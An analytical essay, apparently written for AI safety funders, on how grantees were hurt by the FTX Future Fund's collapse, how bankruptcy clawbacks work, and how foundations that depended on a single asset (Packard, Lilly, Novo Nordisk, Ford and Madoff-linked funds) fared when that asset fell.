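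The fund's staff resigned in an open letter, writing that they were devastated that many committed grants would probably go unpaid (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). It isn't publicly clear how much of the $160 million had reached grantees by then.

The damage extended beyond the fund's direct grantees. Some of those grantees had planned to pass the money on, including Longview Philanthropy, which had a $15 million grant for its own grantmaking. Another Bankman-Fried charity, Building a Stronger Future, paused two remaining payments to the news nonprofit ProPublica. ProPublica's leaders told staff they would pay for the work from other sources, which a researcher living on a $40,000 grant usually doesn't have.

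Some university researchers who had been paid were trying to return their grants before anyone could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* described grantees who were afraid to use the money they had received, or thought it wrong to keep money that might belong to FTX's customers.

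Suppose a safety group received $600,000 in May 2022 and had spent $400,000 of it by November. If the group sets aside the remaining $200,000 in case of a legal demand, it has to find new money for salaries immediately. It may still owe the full $600,000, because spending the money doesn't normally cancel the debt. The group may therefore be worse off than one that never received its grant.

Some larger groups found other funders. The Center for AI Safety had received about $6.5 million from FTX in 2022, and the bankruptcy administrators later sought its records of those payments. Open Philanthropy recommended another $4 million for the group in April 2023. Closures are harder to count, because many of the lost projects had barely started and researchers who leave for other jobs don't usually announce that their projects have ended.

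### What other funders offered

Open Philanthropy had lost much of its own money to falling share prices that year. It invited grantees to apply for help if the fund had never paid them, if they wanted to set aside FTX money to return it, or if the collapse had otherwise disrupted their work. It promised to try to answer urgent requests quickly and most others within six weeks. It also asked donors who might contribute more than $250,000 to get in touch.

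It didn't guarantee any money. Applicants had to meet its ordinary standard for longtermist grants, which it expected to raise, though it would give some weight to stability. It also had no plans to cover grantees who later had to repay FTX. The offer covered AI risk, biosecurity and building the longtermist effective altruism community. In the table above, the three matching areas account for $84 million of the $132 million, so roughly a third of the fund's money had gone to work that was mostly outside the offer. (The categories don't match exactly, and Open Philanthropy separately contacted some grantees in global health and animal welfare.)

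Open Philanthropy's announcement set no budget for the programme. Five months later, a reader asked in the comments how many grants it had made, and nobody answered there.

Other funders offered small or quick grants. Nonlinear, a small AI safety nonprofit, advertised bridge grants of under $10,000 for people waiting on Future Fund money. That could cover one researcher's rent for a few months, but not an organisation's payroll. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn mostly finances, pointed applicants to its existing scheme for quick grants.

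One commenter on Open Philanthropy's November statement argued that it should spend more for a year or so, because the people and projects were the same as before and only the money had gone. Under the earlier assumption that each doubling of a budget adds the same amount of good, an extra dollar does twice as much after half the field's money disappears. Another commenter replied that some FTX projects weren't worth saving, and suggested three-month exit grants for those. Both could be right, since a funder with spare cash should probably spend more after another collapses but should still choose the best projects.

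### How clawbacks work

When a US company goes bankrupt, its administrators can try to recover some payments it made beforehand and share the money among its creditors, on the principle that a company that can't pay its debts shouldn't give away what it has left. The usual claims cover different periods before the bankruptcy filing, which FTX made on 11 November 2022.

| Claim | Usual look-back | Start of the period for FTX |
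| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference: the company repaid one creditor ahead of others | 90 days, or one year for insiders | 13 August 2022 |
| Fraudulent transfer under federal law | Two years | November 2020 |
| Fraudulent transfer under state law | Often four years | November 2018 |

The Future Fund made all its grants in 2022, so they all fell within the two-year lookback period. Grantees who received their money before mid-August were safe only from preference claims, which rarely apply to gifts.

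A payment can be a fraudulent transfer even if the recipient was honest, and sometimes even if the giver was. The administrators can show that the company meant to cheat or delay its creditors. Alternatively, they can show a constructive fraudulent transfer, which means that the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" for the payment and was insolvent at the time or became insolvent as a result.

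Charities are especially exposed to the second version. A landlord who received $100,000 in rent gave FTX the use of an office in return, whereas a safety group that received $100,000 gave FTX nothing that could help repay customers, even if its research was excellent.

A recipient can defend itself by showing that it took the money in good faith and gave value for it, but the law protects it only up to the value it gave. A charity that accepted a grant in good faith but gave nothing in return can still lose all of it. Its employees are much safer, because they worked for their salaries.

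If a person goes bankrupt, US law generally protects their earlier gifts to a qualifying charity from constructive fraud claims, provided the gifts were no more than 15% of the donor's gross income in the year they were made or fitted the donor's past pattern of giving. This exception doesn't cover gifts from companies or gifts made to cheat creditors, so it could give FTX grantees little help.

Administrators also have to decide whether a claim is worth the legal fees. The June figures included 119 grants below $50,000, which totaled about $2 million, or about $17,000 each on average. The 41 largest grants totaled $109 million. Rational administrators would pursue the large grants and perhaps only send letters to the other recipients, but a student with a $20,000 grant couldn't be sure of that. FTX's administrators had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue.

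A commenter on Open Philanthropy's offer argued that insuring grantees against clawbacks could attract lawsuits, since the other side would know that someone could pay. The commenter also distinguished legal clawbacks from "moral" ones, in which a grantee feels obliged to return money that no court has ordered them to return. Moral clawbacks are even harder to insure against, because the grantee decides how much to return.

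### The settlements

The best-documented charity settlement is that of Effective Ventures, a pair of British and American charities that housed several effective altruism projects. In late 2023, Effective Ventures announced that it had paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, an amount equal to everything the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British charity returned $4,246,503, according to a Charity Commission statement quoted by Effective Altruism Forum user habryka. The American charity therefore paid about $22.5 million.

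Businesses got better terms than charities. FTX's administrators had sought $953 million from Bybit and settled for about $228 million, including the sale of the BIT tokens. They also accepted $175 million from Genesis, less than they had asked for. The cases aren't closely comparable, since Genesis was owed money and had lent cash to Alameda. But that difference partly explains the better terms, because a business that traded with FTX had something to bargain with, while a charity had much weaker defences and a reputation to protect.

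Effective Ventures said the settlement money came from FTX's own gifts or from donors who had agreed to this use, so other donations wouldn't be used for it. An outside law firm found no evidence that anyone at the charities had known about the fraud.

The collapse also led Effective Ventures to decide that the Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can would become independent organisations over the next year or two. Sharing a legal entity within Effective Ventures had spared them the work of running separate charities, but it also meant that a claim over one project's grant could threaten the others. A safety group that uses a larger charity to hold its money should ask what happens if another project there has to repay a donor.

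### FTX's Anthropic stake

FTX's bankruptcy estate also owned a block of Anthropic shares. Alameda committed $500 million to the company in October 2021 and received about 44.5 million preferred shares in Anthropic's 2022 funding round, according to Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026). The block was then about 13.6% of Anthropic. The estate sold it in two parts in 2024 for roughly $1.34 billion.

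After the later ten-for-one split, the block would have been about 445 million shares. The values in the table are that number multiplied by the split-adjusted prices given earlier.

| Date | Price per share | Value of the block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alameda's purchase | $1.12 | $0.5bn |
| Estate's sales, 2024 | $3.01 | $1.34bn |
| March 2025 | $5.61 | $2.5bn |
| September 2025 | $14.10 | $6.3bn |
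| May 2026 | $58.90 | $26bn |
| Listing, November 2026 | $83.00 | $37bn |
| 3 December 2026 | $121.04 | $54bn |

At the listing price, the block was worth nearly 28 times what the estate got for it.

Some published estimates of what FTX's Anthropic stake would be worth today are far too high because they ignore dilution. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate's Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) multiplied FTX's 7.84% stake in 2024 by a $1.5 trillion valuation. Anthropic has issued many shares since then, so the same block would now be about 2.6% of the company on a fully diluted count. The $117.6 billion figure is more than three times what those shares would be worth at the listing price.

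Grigera Naón's claim that the buyers got "firesale prices" seems wrong, or at least misleading. If 7.84% of the company sold for $1.34 billion, the buyers valued Anthropic at about $17 billion. Other investors were buying at a valuation of roughly $18 billion that winter. The estate may have accepted a discount of several percent, which is small for such a large block of private shares. Nearly all of the missed gain came from selling in 2024 instead of 2026.

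A forced sale can be expensive even at a fair price, because the seller can't choose when to sell. Here that choice turned out to be worth about $36 billion, though waiting could also have lost money. The estate sold 25 to 30 million locked SOL tokens at around $64 in 2024, and Basis Desk counts this as another missed gain because SOL reached $293 in January 2025. On the day of that report, 20 November 2026, SOL was trading at $68.50, so holding the tokens until then would have gained the estate little.

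The estate turned out not to need the money from its Anthropic shares. It recovered up to $16.3 billion and owed roughly $11 billion at crypto prices from the time of the bankruptcy filing. But its administrators couldn't be sure of either figure early in 2024, and customers had been waiting for over a year. Making their repayment depend on the value of one AI company would have been hard to justify. Some of the gain went to charity anyway, because the Ford Foundation was among the buyers.

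### How AI-company donors differ from FTX

The wealth of Anthropic's donors is much more real than Bankman-Fried's was, because the company has paying customers and investors have traded hundreds of millions of its shares on the public market in a day. But most donors still can't sell, and a new employee of a grantee can't find out within three days whether the donor has sold any shares. A grantee who hires staff because of a donor's paper wealth is making the same bet that the Future Fund's grantees made.

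The risk of depending on one funder also applies to funding from Anthropic shares. The Future Fund went from being a major funder to having no staff in about ten days. A fall in Anthropic shares would almost certainly be slower and less complete, and many separate donors would each decide how to respond, but they would all lose wealth at the same time.

The fraud and the missing customer money caused the worst of the legal trouble for FTX's grantees, and neither applies to donations from AI-company shareholders. FTX's grantees could lose money they had already received because it came from companies that owed billions to their customers. An ordinary fall in the share price reduces what donors can give next year but doesn't force grantees to return past gifts. Up-front cash from an Anthropic employee is therefore safer than up-front cash from FTX was.

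The main exception is a donor with large debts. Suppose an engineer has $10 million of shares and owes a bank $4 million. They give $3 million of shares to a donor-advised fund, and the share price later falls by 70%. The remaining $7 million of shares is now worth $2.1 million, so the engineer may go bankrupt. The charity should still be able to keep the gift, because the engineer had more assets than debts on the day of the gift.

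If the engineer had given away $7 million instead, they would have had $3 million of shares left and $4 million of debt. The gift would have made them insolvent immediately and would probably have been far above 15% of their income. The bank might then have recovered some of the money from the charity.

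## What happened to other foundations that depended on one asset

The Packard Foundation kept nearly all its money in shares of two related companies, lost almost two thirds of it and cut its new grants by about as much. The Lilly Endowment lost a similar part of its wealth in the 2000s, kept its Eli Lilly shares, and later became the largest private foundation in the United States. The JEHT and Picower foundations closed within weeks of the discovery that a fraudster had managed the money behind them.

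### The Packard Foundation

Before he died in 1996, David Packard encouraged the trustees of his family's foundation to keep its shares in Hewlett-Packard, the computer company he had co-founded. They did, and his estate gave the foundation another $6.2 billion of the stock. The foundation's assets peaked at $13.1 billion in 1999 but fell to $4.8 billion by the end of 2002, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cutting Its Losses* (2003). Education Week (2002) reported that Hewlett-Packard's share price dropped from $46.50 to $15.65 in the two years to October 2002.

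The foundation's finance chief told The Daily Record (2003) that 87% of its assets were in Hewlett-Packard and Agilent, which Hewlett-Packard had spun off. Owning both gave the foundation little protection against a slump in technology shares.

The table combines figures from The Chronicle of Philanthropy, including its article *Foundation Assets Sag*, and from the Los Angeles Times article *Nonprofits Yet Another Victim of Dow Rout as Grants Drop Off*. The payments for 2002 and 2003 are the foundation's forecasts from the time.

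| Year | New grants | Payments on new and old grants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | $615m | not reported |
| 2001 | $455m | $463m |
| 2002 | $229m | $406m |
| 2003 | $200m | about $410m |

(The 2001 figure for new grants apparently leaves out a seven-year, $230 million grant to a children's hospital.)

New grants fell by two thirds, but payments fell by only about 11% between 2001 and 2003, because Packard honoured every multi-year grant it had already made. Most of the loss fell on groups that hoped for a renewal or had never applied before. In 2003 the foundation expected to pay out 8.6% of its assets, well above the legal minimum of 5%.

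The foundation also laid off 60 of its 160 staff. A programme that had given 30 tribal colleges more than $20 million for science teaching came to an end. Grants to help nonprofits run themselves better fell from $43.8 million in 2000 to $3 million. The foundation protected its founders' favourite causes, including the hospital and a marine research institute that David Packard had started. A consultant who had worked with it complained that the cuts fell disproportionately on more strategic grants.

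Packard handled the cuts fairly well. It warned grantees by letter in September 2002, wrote again in December to those it was dropping, and set aside at least $20 million to ease their exit. That was only about 5% of the cut to its annual grants budget, so it can't have replaced much of the income grantees lost.

In the summer of 2002, the trustees decided to halve the foundation's holdings in the two companies by the end of 2007, but most of the losses had already occurred. Two decades later, the foundation's assets were still below their 1999 peak.

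Diversified foundations also had to cut spending, but by less. The Rockefeller Foundation, which had 34% of its money in bonds and property, lost 6.7% in 2001 and reduced its spending by 18% the next year, according to The Daily Record.

### Ted Turner's pledge

In September 1997 Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, pledged $1 billion to United Nations causes, about a third of his fortune. He planned to give $100 million a year for ten years in shares of Time Warner, CNN's parent company. The Los Angeles Times article *U.N. Praises Infusion of Cash, Confidence* reported that the total could end up below $1 billion if the shares fell.

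The shares rose at first, then collapsed after Time Warner agreed to merge with the internet company AOL. Turner's stake was worth around $11 billion in 1999, and he sold nearly all of it in 2003 for about $3 billion, according to Fortune (2026).

Turner paid $100 million in each of the first five years, then decided to spread the remaining $500 million over ten years instead of five. He said the fall in the share price was not the reason, because the shares were worth about as much as when he made the pledge, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *New Support Extends Life of United Nations Fund*.

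That may be true of the pledge, but the slump probably cost the United Nations other gifts. In December 2002 Turner said he wanted to replace the fortune he had lost so that he could perhaps give more later (AccessWDUN, 2002). An organisation that had expected further gifts from an $11 billion fortune would have been badly disappointed.

The delay also made the grants worth less. At 5% interest, $50 million a year for ten years is worth about 11% less than $100 million a year for five. The loss could be much larger for AI safety. If a grant loses 10% of its value each year and has a 15% chance each year of coming too late, as in the earlier examples, the slower schedule does 37% less good.

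Ten years after the pledge, Turner had paid $655 million, according to Capital Research Center's *Ted Turner’s $1 Billion Gift to the U.N*. The foundation he created to distribute the money by then depended less on him. UN News' *UN Foundation passes $1 billion mark in funds donated to key causes* reported that in its first eight years the foundation and a sister organisation had passed on more than $600 million from Turner, and that other donors had provided another $400 million.

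### JEHT, Picower and the Madoff fraud

On 11 December 2008 the New York fund manager Bernard Madoff admitted that his investment business was a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid earlier investors with money from newer ones. The Picower Foundation then closed. Madoff had managed all of its $1 billion, according to The Tech's *Madoff Collapse Wipes Out $2M Grant from Picower Foundation* (2009).

The JEHT Foundation, which worked on criminal justice and fair elections, depended on two donors, Jeanne Levy-Church and Kenneth Levy-Church. They gave away more than $20 million a year through it, and Madoff managed their money, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Three Foundations Close After Losing Money in Alleged Ponzi Scheme*. Within days of Madoff's fraud coming to light, JEHT stopped all grants and announced that it would close. Blue Mass Group's *Many justice related foundations closing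 due to the Madoff Ponzi scheme* (2009) reported that JEHT's president had emailed grantees to say it couldn't pay what it still owed on multi-year grants. Packard, by contrast, paid the remaining years of its grants.

Some grantees made large cuts. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Feeling the Loss* reports that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) lost $1.5 million that JEHT and Picower had promised over four years, and cut 36 jobs, a tenth of its national staff. It also reports that Human Rights Watch lost a $550,000 grant and laid off 12 of its 270 staff. The lost grants can't have caused all of these cuts. The ACLU lost $375,000 a year, which would pay for perhaps four people, and the recession was also reducing other donations.

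Smaller groups were more exposed. LawFuel reported that some public-interest legal groups expected to lose up to a third of their budgets. In Texas, JEHT had been about to give millions of dollars to pilot projects on youth crime, according to D Magazine. Local officials had met its staff to discuss the money, but no one had a grant they could enforce.

JEHT had been the largest funder of the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal charity in Alabama. EJI said the foundation had provided most of the money for its challenge to life sentences without parole for 13- and 14-year-olds. The charity kept going, and in 2012 it won a US Supreme Court ruling against mandatory life sentences without parole for children. EJI may not be typical of JEHT's grantees, however, because projects that closed quietly in 2009 are much harder to trace.

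The Ford Foundation and Atlantic Philanthropies contacted some JEHT grantees about urgent needs. By April 2009, Elisa Massimino, who ran the advocacy group Human Rights First, thought the emergency help was nearly over and was more worried about 2010 and later. JEHT's president told The World (2013) that few other funders supported its causes, which is also true of AI safety.

The Picower family had plenty of money left. Jeffry Picower had taken far more out of Madoff's fund than he put in, and his estate agreed to return the $7.2 billion difference to Madoff's victims. His widow later gave $104 million over two years through a new foundation, according to JTA's *Foundation headed by widow of Madoff's largest beneficiary grants $104 million* (2014). A lawsuit against the family had raised fears that the trustee for Madoff's victims would also demand that charities return past grants, but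 after the settlement he presumably had little reason to.

### The Lilly Endowment

The Lilly Endowment is the best example of a foundation that did well by keeping its founders' shares. The family behind the drugmaker Eli Lilly created it in 1937 with gifts of company stock. At the end of 2025, Eli Lilly shares made up $99.1 billion of its $105.9 billion in total assets, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

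For a long time it looked like a bad one.

| Date | Total assets |
| --- | --- |
| 2000 (peak) | $15.6bn |
| End of 2010 | $5.3bn |
| End of 2015 | $11.8bn |
| End of 2016 | $10.3bn |
| End of 2024 | $79.9bn |
| End of 2025 | $105.9bn |

Lilly Endowment lost two thirds of its value and took more than sixteen years to pass its old peak. Bloomberg's *Lilly Endowment Hits $80 Billion, Topping Gates as Largest in US* (2025) attributed the later rise to Eli Lilly's weight-loss and diabetes drugs. Unlike a foundation intended to exist forever, a donor who expects the decisive years of AI to come before 2032 can't wait that long for a recovery.

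In 2006 the endowment's chairman announced a plan to sell $2 billion of the shares by 2010. Indianapolis Business Journal reported that the endowment had sold $390 million by September 2008 and sold nothing in 2009, when the rest of the stock market surged. If the unsold $1.6 billion grew as fast as the endowment's whole holding did after 2009, it was worth about $33 billion at the end of 2025. Dropping the plan made the endowment much richer, but nobody in 2006 could have had good reason to expect that.

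The endowment also limits the risk of having 94% of its assets in Eli Lilly shares. It holds about $3.4 billion in cash and bonds, nearly as much as the $3.59 billion of grants it approved in 2025, and owes only $138 million in unpaid grants. If the shares fell by two thirds again, it would have about $40 billion left and could easily pay those grants.

Dividends and interest covered only about a fifth of the grants the foundation approved in 2025, so it has to sell shares every year to meet the US payout rule. This is similar to selling in stages, but very slow.

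### The Novo Nordisk Foundation

The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark increased its grants during a severe fall in the value of its main asset. It controls the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the enzyme maker Novonesis through a company called Novo Holdings. Novo Holdings' assets fell 34% in 2025, from 1.06 trillion to 694 billion Danish kroner (about $107 billion), according to Fierce Biotech's *Novo Holdings sees assets shrink by a 3rd*. Subtracting its other investments implies that its shares in the two companies lost about 45% of their value.

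That year the foundation awarded a record 10.9 billion kroner in grants. Novo Nordisk Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* forecasts 11.9 billion for 2026.

It could do this partly because its 2025 grants were only 1.6% of its reduced assets, and the US 5% rule doesn't apply in Denmark. The two companies also paid Novo Holdings 15.4 billion kroner in dividends, up from 13.0 billion the year before. Dividends depend on profits, and Novo Nordisk's net profit rose slightly in 2025 even as investors lost confidence in its future.

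The foundation had also diversified for years without giving up control. Novo Holdings had 238 billion kroner in other investments at the end of 2025, almost nine times the 26.8 billion the foundation owed in grants. Over ten years, these investments produced about half of Novo Holdings' results.

The fall isn't over, though. Novo Nordisk's shares peaked at just over 1,000 kroner in June 2024. On 4 November 2026, an executive sold some at 285 kroner, according to a company disclosure. Novo Nordisk expected sales and operating profit to fall by 4% to 12% in 2026. In March, the chief executive of Novo Holdings said it was holding back on new investments until it had better answers to some of its questions about them, according to Awesome Capital's *Novo Holdings Curbs Funding by Billions* (2026).

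If dividends halved, they would no longer cover the 9.8 billion kroner that the foundation may pay out in 2026. It would have to draw on its other investments, which could cover the gap for decades.

The foundation can't simply sell its stake in Novo Nordisk, because owning the company is part of its mission. In November 2025 the foundation's chair also became chair of the company, to help turn it around. Few Anthropic shareholders will ever have that much influence over the business they depend on.

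### The Ford Foundation

In 1955 the Ford Foundation owned 83.4% of Ford Motor's stock, according to *Investing with Purpose*, Binfarè and Zimmerschied's 2023 study of foundation portfolios. The foundation had wanted for years to sell at least 15% of its holding to diversify, Time reported in *The Ford Family Sells*.

The Ford Foundation's shares in Ford Motor Company were difficult to sell because the company was private and the shares had no votes. The foundation and the New York Stock Exchange both insisted that shares sold to the public carry votes, while the Ford family feared losing control. In 1954 the foundation's finance committee met almost 20 times on how to sell the stock, according to Financial History (2017). In the end the family kept 40% of the votes. The foundation sold its first shares to the public in January 1956 and its last in 1974.

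Diversification didn't protect the foundation from every loss. By 1974, inflation and weak share prices had strained its finances. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *No More Wiggle Room* reported that it lost 14% of its assets in 2002 and made cuts. But it never lost most of its money to one carmaker's decline.

The Ford Foundation says it has given away about $80 billion, adjusted for inflation. The Lilly Endowment is far richer today, but its *History and Founders* puts its total grants through the end of 2024 at only $15.2 billion. The comparison favors Ford, because the Lilly figure isn't adjusted for inflation and Ford started with much more money. Even so, a foundation's present wealth can be a poor measure of what its investments achieved, particularly for a cause that needs money early.

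### The selection problem

The best-known foundations with one main shareholding are mostly those whose shares happened to do well. Charles Skorina & Company's *Foundation Investing* (2025) ranked US foundations by their returns over the five years to 2023. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which holds Nvidia shares, came first with 72.7% a year, and the Lilly Endowment came second with 38.2%.

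A foundation whose only stock became worthless in 2001 probably closed or stayed too small to appear in any ranking, so this ranking is weak support for holding a single company's shares. Rankings also depend on the year. Packard had become one of the largest US foundations by 1998 because it relied on one company's shares, and it shrank afterwards for the same reason.

Binfarè and Zimmerschied tried to reduce this problem. They used tax returns from 1991 to 2016 and looked up the largest shareholding of every foundation that had more than $250 million at any point after 2001, even if it later shrank. They called a foundation concentrated if one company made up more than 30% of its shares. About 12% of their yearly observations met this test.

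The concentrated foundations earned about 1.6 percentage points more per year than the others, but they took so much more risk that their return per unit of risk was lower. The single stocks they held returned 18% a year on average, compared with 11% for the market, and had volatility of 41%, compared with the market's 17.5%.

Most of that advantage disappears once losses and gains compound. By the earlier formula for median values, typical yearly growth is roughly the average return minus σ²/2. For the single stocks, this gives 18% − 8.4% = 9.6% a year. For the market, it gives 11% − 1.5% = 9.5%. Binfarè and Zimmerschied cite a similar formula, with returns adjusted for inflation, for the most a foundation can spend each year without shrinking over time. By this measure, a typical foundation that held one of these stocks could have spent hardly more than one that owned the whole market.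 (This is rough, because the 41% probably mixes differences between companies with swings over time.)

Even this study doesn't fully avoid the selection problem. It leaves out foundations that one share ruined before 2001 but includes small ones that grew past $250 million because of a winning share. The researchers also assumed that foundations with one main holding in 2001 had already had it in 1991, so they would have missed any that sold a failing share in between. And they dropped the most extreme yearly returns, both high and low, which matter most to a foundation with one stock.

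No study of foundation portfolios seems to have corrected for survivorship bias. A better study would list every foundation that depended on one company in 2001, however small, and follow each until today or until it closed. The tax returns are online, so someone could do this. Until then, the studies of individual shares are the better guide, because they include the companies that failed.

### Why some survived

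The table compares the seven cases.

| Donor or foundation | Main asset and part of wealth | Fall | Effect on grants | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Packard | Hewlett-Packard and Agilent, 87% | 63% in three years | New grants cut by two thirds | Below its peak two decades later |
| Turner | Time Warner, most of his fortune | About 73% | Half the pledge delayed | He sold near the low |
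| JEHT | Its donors' money with Madoff | Apparently total | Stopped at once | None |
| Picower | Money with Madoff, 100% | Total | Stopped | The widow started a new foundation |
| Lilly | Eli Lilly, over 90% | Two thirds in nine years | Continued; $453m in 2016 | Nearly seven times its old peak |
| Novo Nordisk | Two companies, 66% after the fall | 34% in 2025 | Rose to a record | Not yet |
| Ford | Ford Motor, almost everything before 1956 | Sold the shares over 18 years | Continued | Not applicable |

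Fraud most clearly separated the foundations that closed from those that survived. Packard and Lilly each lost around two thirds of their assets but survived, because their shares were real and could still fund many grants at a third of their old price. Picower thought its fund manager had diversified its money, but every dollar was in the same false accounts. Reserves protect a foundation against this kind of loss only if a separate institution holds them.

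Packard, Turner and Lilly could all sell their shares on any trading day, so none of them had to break a promise when the price was low, though they then had to sell more shares to raise the same amount. How much they lost depended on whether they were willing to sell earlier, and loyalty to a founder or a company usually kept them from doing so. The Ford Foundation wanted to sell but needed years of negotiation first. Anthropic's donors face a similar delay until their lockups end, but it lasts months rather than years.

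Among the foundations with real assets, the amount they had promised relative to their wealth mattered more than how far their assets fell. Packard had promised so much in future payments that it had little left for new grants. The Novo Nordisk Foundation lost a third of its assets but was barely affected, because it was giving away less than 2% a year. If it had been giving away 10% before the fall, the same grants would have taken 15% of its remaining assets, and dividends would have covered only a small part of them.

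A safety funder that wants to spend most of its money within ten years can't copy the Novo Nordisk Foundation's low spending. It probably can't count on dividends either, since young AI companies tend to put their cash into computing power. It has to fund its promised grants with money from shares it has already sold.
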